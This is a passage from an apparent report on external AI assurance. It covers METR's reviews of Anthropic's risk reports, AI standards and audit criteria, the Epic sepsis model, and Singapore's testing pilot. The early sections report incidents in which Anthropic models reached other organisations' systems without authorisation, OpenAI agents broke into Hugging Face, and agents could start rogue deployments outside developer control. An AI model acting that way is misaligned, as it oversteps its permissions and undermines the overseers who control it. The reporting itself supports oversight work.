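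Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept their conclusions.

For the section on automated research, METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that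 METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR examined a specific threshold in Anthropic's policy, which treats progress as dramatically accelerated if the company observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it described exceeding two as "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

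In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The published wording was firmer than the company's private view, and only a reviewer who had seen both versions could have told the public so.

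METR's wider assessment, published the same day, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the main result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes two, the result doesn't establish whether the rate has at least doubled. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

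Readers cannot fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have interpreted it differently.

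Ajeya Cotra thinks the threshold was crossed (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Anthropic said in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed. METR's work may have influenced the change, but Anthropic already had the underlying data.

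The terms of review changed during the assessment. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. In March the company could have suppressed a critical review altogether, and the November redactions show that it can still withhold most of the important evidence behind one.

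### The incident Anthropic found while preparing

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, attributes the search to events at OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR also investigated that break-in.

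According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Employees came across them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

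Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering records for METR, and the discovery did not depend on METR reading any transcripts. A company that hands over a set of records has to find them and decide whether the set is complete, and it may discover that its earlier search rested on a wrong assumption. Anthropic had been wrong about which tests could reach the internet. A reviewer who had asked only for the known incidents would have received an accurate account of those three and would not have learned of the fourth.

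The January incident also predates METR's two March reviews and its May review, all of which concerned Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not discover the incident until August, so it could not have told METR about it during those reviews. The discovery supports METR's recommendation in the 2025 pilot that the company put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, because a report of no worrying incidents is only as reliable as the search for them.

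### One exercise with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, presents a pilot in which METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It examines whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a rogue deployment, meaning that the agents keep running without the developer's permission or control.

METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one on all four. The companies had to approve any non-public evidence in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the report itself. METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed no information important to its conclusions.

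METR found that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust, according to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026). The assessment excluded subtler ways agents might undermine human control.

Under this arrangement METR writes its own account of the risk instead of responding to a company's account, as it does when it reviews a company's report. The shared assessment period and questions also make it harder for a company to choose a flattering moment or leave out an awkward subject. But a company can still keep its most revealing evidence private, and the exercise covers only developers that volunteered.

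### How government testing compares

Government institutes mostly examine the model itself. The UK's AI Security Institute can find flaws the developer does not know about when it tests models before release, as it did with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. METR's reviewers worked largely from evidence Anthropic had produced, so they were better placed to find faults in the company's reasoning than new faults in its models.

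The institute's testers get a model earlier but have less time with it. They had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while METR's 2025 pilot took about ten weeks. They can't find out in a week of testing whether a company miscounted its survey answers or gave the public a more confident account than it gave its managers.

Developers also use government results in their own arguments. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that the model was more willing than its predecessors to help with AI safety research, and acknowledged that the UK institute had found refusals especially common in earlier models. METR, which examined Anthropic's conclusions about the change, initially wanted more analysis of the cause of the improvement, but dropped the point after Anthropic explained it privately.

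Testing an unreleased model is itself risky, because testers often switch off safeguards to see what the model can do. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened this way. Anthropic also mentions a separate incident that the UK institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Government testers, like companies, therefore need secure test environments and a way to report their own accidents.

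### Did the reviews come before or after release?

METR's 2025 pilot and its three reviews of arguments about Opus 4.6 all came after the public had access to the models, too late to stop the original releases. They could still improve Anthropic's later reports and decisions.

METR has also evaluated models before release, on terms that gave the developer more influence over what was published. In September 2026 it published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, and gave METR ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording.

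| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 report | Anthropic's argument and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Weeks after release |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's test scores, plus a few METR tests | Editing, with METR's approval | Before release |
| Assessment of research speed | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction | Not tied to a release |

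The deeper reviews can also be out of date when they appear. METR published its review of the August section on automated research 113 days after the report's cut-off date of 15 July. By then, METR had published pre-release evaluations of two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

For some risks, a review timed to public release also comes too late. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public deployment is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. The August report covers a model that Anthropic intends to use only internally. Mowshowitz describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. A review scheduled around public release would never examine such a model, so an outside review would have to come before employees start using it widely.

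### What can these reviews certify?

METR can credibly state that an argument holds together given the evidence it saw, that particular redactions were reasonable, or that a public report differs from the private one. These statements are useful to people who cannot read the confidential version, but they do not establish that the developer's evidence is true or complete. The 2025 pilot included unredacted documents, a feature of the second of the four AI Assurance Levels, but METR could do little of the independent checking that level requires.

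In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its later reviews go much deeper but still lack an independent criterion. Anthropic wrote the claims that METR assessed. It also set the threshold for accelerated research, and had updated its definition of that threshold since its previous risk report. METR can judge whether it is reasonable to call a risk "very low", but no outside body has defined that term.

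No outside body required the reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so when the report appeared. METR examined the report by agreement with Anthropic, whose argument it was checking.

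## Against what standards are AI systems judged?

METR had no outside standard for a "very low" risk when it reviewed Anthropic's reports. Auditors of more ordinary AI systems have plenty of standards. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, counted 44 published international AI standards in July 2026 and 48 more in development. But the major published standards it lists mostly define terms, describe methods or set requirements for organisations, so an auditor will usually have to look elsewhere for a limit on how often a system may be wrong.

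### Standards for organisations, products and auditors

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep records. An outside body can check that the organisation meets these requirements and issue a certificate.

A product standard covers the system itself. In its fullest form, it would specify how well the system must perform, for example how often hiring software may reject a qualified applicant. Most technical standards for AI specify only how to measure performance. The draft standard ISO/IEC 23282, for example, covers how to choose, run and interpret tests of systems that process language. A company that follows it should get a meaningful score but still has to decide what score is good enough.

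Auditors have standards for their own work too. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. ISAE 3000, the accountants' general assurance standard, covers almost any subject. Neither sets a performance requirement for AI, so an auditor can follow both and still have no standard for judging how well the system performs.

### A certified company with a biased product

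Brown points out that an organisation with excellent governance documents can still deploy a biased hiring model. Suppose a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sells software that reads job applications and decides who gets an interview. Its procedure requires a bias test before each release, a manager's approval of the result, and a quarterly check of live decisions. Staff tested the current version on applications for office jobs and found that it rejected very few qualified applicants of either sex. The manager signed the report.

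A customer then uses the software to hire warehouse staff. It gives interviews to 98 percent of qualified men but only 85 percent of qualified women, perhaps because it learned from the records of a mostly male workforce. If 400 qualified women apply before the next quarterly check, the software wrongly rejects about 60 of them, compared with eight at the men's rate.

A certification auditor who visits that quarter checks the procedure, the test report, the approval and the monitoring plan, and finds them all in order. The auditor is not required to measure how the software treats warehouse applicants, so the company can keep its certificate while the software rejects them. A sharp auditor might object that the procedure ignores new uses by customers. The management system also helps, because its quarterly check should eventually expose the problem.

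### The NIST framework

In the United States, many organisations use the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. It groups the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies and decide who is responsible for AI risks.
- Map: describe the system's use, the people it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test the system and track the risks.
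- Manage: decide which risks to treat, and whether development or deployment should go ahead.

The hiring company would have done better under "map" if it had listed warehouse jobs as a separate use. The framework sets no limit on how many qualified women the software may reject, because NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance.

NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance, without a pass mark or a certification scheme, so nobody can be certified against it. A company can truthfully claim to follow it after doing very little, since the company chooses which parts apply and how far to take them. An auditor can still use the framework if the company first turns the parts it has chosen into specific commitments.

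NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. A year later the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework. Removing them would change which harms the framework prompts companies to consider, but the framework would still have no pass mark.

### The European standards

Europe is trying to write standards with legal force. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. Once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that complies with it benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must then disprove conformity. If the standard is weak, a company could therefore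 benefit from this presumption even when its system is inadequate.

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards in ten areas for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They have finished one of the ten, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, they adopted this standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

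The table combines Luxembourg's July list with the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Area | Standard | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July, in effect since October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | With the Commission since December 2025, still in development in July |
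| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Due to reach the Commission by 15 June, still in development in July |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development in July |
| Accuracy, robustness | Part of prEN 18229 in February | Missing from July's list of major projects |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development in July |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July |

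EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its business, including governance, documentation and control of a system over its life. It gives companies a clearer route to meeting one of their duties, but it does not help with the hiring company's problem. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect in announcing that it "changes everything". The drafts that deal most directly with how a system behaves, such as those on accuracy and data, are still missing.

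Europe could not simply use ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, because the Commission considers its goals and definitions inconsistent with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC have been considering whether to adopt it as a European standard without harmonising it. If they do, a supplier could advertise a certificate with "EN" in its name that gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, and buyers may well not realise this.

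### Why the European standards are late

The original deadline was April 2025, according to slides published by the Council of the European Union. The Commission later moved it to August 2026. CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026 because they needed consensus among European stakeholders and each draft had to go through editing, an assessment by the Commission, consultation and votes.

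EN 18286 shows how long this can take. Its public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote, closed at the end of January 2026. The draft failed on both voting criteria, the number of countries in favour and their share of the population, and drew 1,288 comments. The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in March to deal with objections. A formal vote followed and closed on 11 June, according to the standard's catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

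By then CEN and CENELEC had changed their procedures to save time. They set a target of the last quarter of 2026 and gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A draft that passes its enquiry can also skip the formal vote. The committee then deals with the comments only in the next version, so companies and auditors may have to work with a text whose faults reviewers have already pointed out.

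Outsiders can't easily judge whether that trade is a good one, because the drafts are confidential. In November the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Legislators have also had to adjust to the late standards, which the EU cited when it amended the AI Act in July (European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026)).

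### Do AI audits need new standards?

Brown thinks the profession already has good rules for auditors and lacks only criteria for AI systems. Accountants may normally presume that criteria from a recognised body are suitable, but AI auditors mostly have to develop criteria for each engagement and show that they are suitable. This takes more work, and the resulting criteria are easier to dispute.

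Brown's best evidence comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms. The Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000 after lobbying in which Brown's company took part. Most requirements concerned procedure, such as whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its own policies. The large accounting firms could check these, but auditors struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved. They had to build criteria from the text of the law and fill the gaps themselves, so two firms could have held similar platforms to different standards.

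Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that a growing number of inconsistent and outdated standards can do harm, and that a standard written today is unlikely to be sufficient in a year. They want a permanent board to keep audit standards up to date, as independent bodies do in aviation, nuclear energy, accounting and medicines.

Fixed standards for AI systems can become outdated for several reasons. Developers can change a product quickly, as when ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, image input and image generation in less than a year. Outsiders can also change what a model does after an audit. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a use that internal auditors had neither foreseen nor tested. Once a test is public, developers can train on it, deliberately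 or by accident. Even a private test can leak, as when OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

The pace of model releases supports Manheim and colleagues' position on tests of what models can do. A standard that named particular dangerous abilities, or a particular benchmark, would be out of date before auditors could use it. Gomez and colleagues put the pace at one major release about every 110 days. At that rate, about ten major releases would have come out between the Commission's first request for standards in May 2023 and the publication of EN 18286. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, or about every 16 releases.

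Brown has the better argument on how auditors should work, because rules about independence, evidence and reporting do not depend on what a model can do. The current version of ISAE 3000 dates from 2013, before any of these models existed, and the Commission could still apply it to platform algorithms a decade later. Some criteria for AI systems should last too. For example, a limit on how many qualified applicants a company may reject can stay the same when the software changes, although auditors have to repeat the test.

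A standards board would therefore be most useful for criteria that go out of date quickly, but only if it worked much faster than existing bodies. Manheim and colleagues also want developers, auditors, governments and the public to stay involved throughout, which usually slows the work. The board might consult widely on its lasting rules and let a technical panel issue test requirements that expire after six months. Critics would then have a regular chance to object, and no old test would stay in use by default.

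The two sides would still disagree about discretion. Manheim and colleagues want to empower auditors rather than give them standard procedures, so that they can follow up a risk nobody anticipated. Brown wants criteria that meet the accountants' tests, including that different examiners reach similar results. An auditor with wide discretion might have caught something like AutoGPT, but would find it harder to fail a company that asks which requirement it broke. For a decision to deploy, an auditor needs at least some criteria specific enough to show which requirement was broken, and the freedom to report other concerns separately.

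### Turning "appropriate accuracy" into a criterion

The AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* defines audit criteria as observable or verifiable conditions, all of which a system must satisfy. The auditor must be able to reach an unambiguous opinion on each one from evidence available during the audit. "Appropriate" accuracy does not meet that definition, but the hiring company and its warehouse customer could replace it with a criterion that does.

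Judging hiring software first requires a metric. Accuracy, which usually means the share of decisions that are correct, can mislead. If only 10 percent of applicants are qualified, software that rejects everyone is 90 percent accurate. A better metric is the share of qualified applicants whom the software rejects. Like the hospital's letter-sorting system, the software also needs a limit on false alarms, which here are interviews for unqualified applicants. Someone also has to define "qualified". It could mean that two recruiters who have not seen the software's decision agree that the applicant meets the advertised requirements, with a third settling disagreements.

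The population is everyone who applied for the customer's warehouse jobs in the past six months, so the company's test on office jobs would not count. The criterion has to cover men and women separately, because an average can hide a higher error rate in one group. If the software wrongly rejects four of 400 qualified men and 28 of 400 qualified women, the overall rate is 4 percent but the rate for women is 7 percent.

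The two companies might set the threshold at 5 percent because the customer's own recruiters wrongly reject 8 percent, and they should record that reason before the test.

The sample has to be large enough to test the threshold. To find 400 qualified men and 400 qualified women when one applicant in ten is qualified, recruiters have to read about 8,000 applications. If two recruiters each spend three minutes on every application, the reading takes 800 hours in total, more than half a year's work for one of the bank reviewers in the earlier headcount.

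The pass rule sets how many wrongful rejections the software can make in each group and still pass. A limit of 20, which is 5 percent of 400, would let software with a true rate of 6 percent pass in a given group almost one time in four, by luck. With a limit of 12, software with a true rate of exactly 5 percent passes in a given group about 4 percent of the time.

| Part | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of qualified applicants rejected, and share of unqualified applicants interviewed |
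| Population | All applicants for the customer's warehouse jobs in the past six months, men and women separately |
| Threshold | At most 5 percent of qualified and 20 percent of unqualified applicants |
| Sample | Random applications, read until they include 400 qualified men and 400 qualified women, all run through the current version |
| Pass rule | At most 12 wrongful rejections in each group of 400, and at most 20 percent of the unqualified applicants in each group interviewed |

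The biased software would wrongly reject about 60 of the women and clearly fail. Some good software would also fail under the strict rule. A version that wrongly rejects 2 percent of each group would meet the limit for both groups about 88 percent of the time, but one that wrongly rejects 3 percent would meet it only about a third of the time, even though 3 percent is well within the threshold. The company could pay for a larger sample, which would distinguish 3 percent from 5 percent more reliably.

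The result also depends on how the recruiters label applications. If they undervalue women's applications in the same way as the software, they will label some qualified women as unqualified, and the test will count the software's rejections of those women as correct. The auditor can reduce this risk by removing names and other signs of sex before the recruiters read the applications, and by having outside recruiters relabel a few hundred of them.

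## How can an organisation assure a system it bought?

Most organisations that use AI buy at least some of it, and suppliers rarely let buyers examine the model or its training data. In 2025, 88 percent of the US hospitals that used AI had tools from a third-party developer, and 75 percent had tools from the company that supplies their electronic health records (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). A buyer can still test a system on its own cases, use the contract to require information from the supplier, restrict what the system does, and introduce it gradually.

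### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the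 study found 0.63.

The alerts were also poor. With the threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 patients, or 18 percent, but only 843 of them, about one in eight, had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis. Doctors were already treating most of the 843 it identified, and only 183 had not received antibiotics in time.

The two accuracy figures differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was partly predicting what doctors had already noticed. The researchers used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. One of them,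 Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was not the clinically useful one. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on the result from Michigan, a single health system, could have been as wrong about its own patients as one that relied on Epic's result.

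### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It beat the original at all four, but its performance varied:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
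|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60 percent of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. Of every 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 develop sepsis. Even with Michigan's own threshold, the model catches only 25 of them and also flags about 163 patients who do not have it.

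The model did better at the two sites where more cases began in the emergency department. A hospital might therefore limit it to that department at first, though four sites are weak evidence and the researchers did not compare departments directly. All four sites had adjusted the model before using it, so the results do not apply to a hospital that installs it unadjusted. The study also did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

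The original model stayed in use after its bad results. In August 2025, three years after the replacement appeared, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

### Which hospitals test their models?

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals for the journal *Health Affairs*. The University of Minnesota, where Nong works, reports that about 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had used their own patient data to evaluate the models for accuracy, and 44 percent had done so for bias.

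These percentages appear to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Including those that tested just some or a few raises the 2023 figures to about 80 percent for accuracy and 73 percent for bias. By 2024, 71 percent of hospitals with predictive models had tested all or most of them for accuracy, and 57 percent for bias, but the average hides large differences:

| Hospitals with predictive AI, 2024 | Tested all or most models for accuracy | For bias | Monitored all or most after launch |
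|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Small, remote "critical access" hospitals | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| All other hospitals | 74% | 60% | 61% |

Hospitals reported these figures themselves, about half of those surveyed did not respond, and "tested" could mean anything from a careful study to a quick check. Even so, the gap between independent hospitals and the rest is large enough to take seriously. Nong and colleagues also found that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them, so the hospitals that know least about how their models work may also be least likely to test them.

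Many rural hospitals lack the technical expertise, resources and patient volume to adapt or maintain models from outside, according to the American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026). Money alone can't fix the low patient volume, which limits how precisely a hospital can measure a model's performance. Suppose a small hospital sees 30 sepsis cases a year and the model catches 18 of them. The true catch rate could plausibly be from 42 to 75 percent. With 100 cases and 60 caught, the range narrows to about 50 to 69 percent, but the hospital would need more than three years to see that many cases.

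Small hospitals could pool their results. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study each ran the same analysis and combined the results without sharing patient records. Rural hospitals with similar patients and laboratories could do the same with one shared team of analysts. Each hospital would still have to check that its own data reaches the model correctly.

The survey's evaluation figures cover only predictive AI. By 2025, 77 percent of hospitals also used generative AI, most often to write clinical notes from recorded consultations. Those notes are harder to test than predictions, because a wrong note may never be checked against an outcome.

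### Silent trials and staged release

A hospital can test a sepsis model on past patient records before buying it, which is inexpensive and can quickly rule out a bad product. But old records may include laboratory results that staff entered hours after the model would have needed them, so the model can perform better in the test than it would in live use.

A hospital can test a system it bought by running a silent trial. The model scores current patients, but the doctors and nurses treating them do not see the scores. Analysts later compare the scores with what happened to the patients. The trial also exposes practical faults, such as a data feed that stops at weekends.

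Keeping the scores hidden matters because alerts change the outcomes that analysts use to judge the model. The 2026 study counted patients as having sepsis only if they had organ damage and a clinician had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a patient with organ damage from another cause may count as a correct prediction. If early antibiotics prevent the organ damage, a correct alert will count as a false alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that the first effect may have inflated their results, though sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts, so they ran the old model silently after the new one took over and compared the two on the same patients.

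A silent trial can't show how staff will respond, so the next step is a staged release. The hospital might turn the alerts on in one department, measure how quickly patients get antibiotics and how many alerts nurses dismiss, then add departments one at a time. If it chooses the order at random, the departments still waiting provide a fair comparison. It should also set a stop rule beforehand, such as turning the alerts off if nurses dismiss more than 95 percent of them. In the 2026 study, suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

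A large hospital with 700 sepsis cases a year would see 100 in less than two months, so a silent trial need not delay deployment much. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends matching the amount of evaluation and monitoring to the risk before, during and after introduction. A hospital could reasonably skip some of these steps for a tool that predicts missed appointments.

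### What to ask for in the contract

A buyer has the most influence over a supplier before it signs. The sepsis model's history suggests terms that a hospital could ask for:

| Term | What the supplier would provide | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The patients, dates and definition of sepsis behind each accuracy figure | Epic's reported accuracy depended on billing codes |
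| Known limits | The data the model needs and the patients it cannot score reliably | Staff may otherwise take silence for safety |
| Notice of changes | 60 days' warning of a new version, with test results | Earlier tests do not cover the new version |
| Return to the old version | The right to keep or restore it for six months | The hospital needs time to repeat its silent trial |
| Records | Every score, with its time and the model's version | Analysts cannot check alerts without them |
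| Freedom to test | Permission to hire outside testers and publish results | Other buyers can learn from a failure |
| Incident reports | Warnings of serious faults at other customers | One hospital may see too few cases to notice |

If the product runs on a language model from another company, the supplier needs similar notice from that company, or it can't warn the hospital in time.

Small buyers will struggle to get these terms. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's record system, and replacing it would be far more expensive than tolerating a weak sepsis model. Hospitals that negotiate together have a better chance. Even a good contract is of limited use to a buyer without testing staff. For example, a hospital that cannot test a new version gains little from 60 days' notice of it.

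### Singapore's testing pilot

Singapore has tried to provide buyers with the testers they lack. In February 2025 its media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, the regulator's non-profit subsidiary, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or heading for use, and the tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed it. Testers examined the whole application rather than just the language model inside it, because the connections to a company's data and software can fail too.

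The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve served employees and five served outside users. Most deployers wanted to know about accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to their use, and harmful content. Standard benchmarks rarely helped, except for checking content that outside users would see.

The AI Verify Foundation reports that participants found it hard even to decide what to test. None had suitable test data ready, so people and AI systems had to create realistic, hostile and unusual test cases. Human reviewers could not mark the answers fast enough, and many teams used a second language model as a judge, although such models also make mistakes.

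Suppose a chatbot gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong. A judge that catches 80 percent of wrong answers but also rejects 10 percent of good ones will flag 40 wrong answers and 95 good ones. The measured error rate will be 13.5 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent. Experts need to mark a sample themselves to find out how far off the judge is.

The pilot became a permanent "sandbox" in July 2025. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), tests last up to three months and end in a published case study, but do not count as regulatory approval. By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation. For example, the firm Guardrails AI tested a chatbot at Changi General Hospital that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses.

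Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, announced that Singapore also drew on the sandbox when it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmark tests and simulated attacks on generative AI. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that on 14 October the regulator named the first five accredited testing firms, including PwC Singapore and Resaro, and published a starter kit for testing AI agents. The kit covers whether an agent reached the right result, which tools it used, what information it accessed and whether it respected its permissions.

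The pilot produced useful advice on how to test and helped create a market for testers. It provides much less evidence on whether outside tests prevent harm. Its participants were willing to have their products examined, and its organisers wanted to promote the use of generative AI. Still, a hospital in Singapore can now hire a tester whose competence someone has checked, an option most small US hospitals would find useful.

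### A framework tried at two organisations

Technical tests can miss that nobody needed the system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader review that covers everything from the reasons for building a system to monitoring it in use. The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and those the system affects. The assessor then uses a matrix of who is responsible at each stage to guide interviews. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, and grades each part of the work on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The process and its results are graded separately because a careful team can still build a poor system.

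The researchers tried the method on two systems. The first labelled business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut it down. They interviewed four employees there. The second was meant to help a public agency allocate housing resources and was still in testing. They interviewed seven people there, three of whom would use the system.

At the firm, managers had pushed for the document tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. Its designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model would affect people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the model, so some knowledge had left with departing staff. Kim and colleagues conclude that a review with limited resources is most valuable early, before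 an organisation has spent much on the system. For a buyer, that means before signing the contract.

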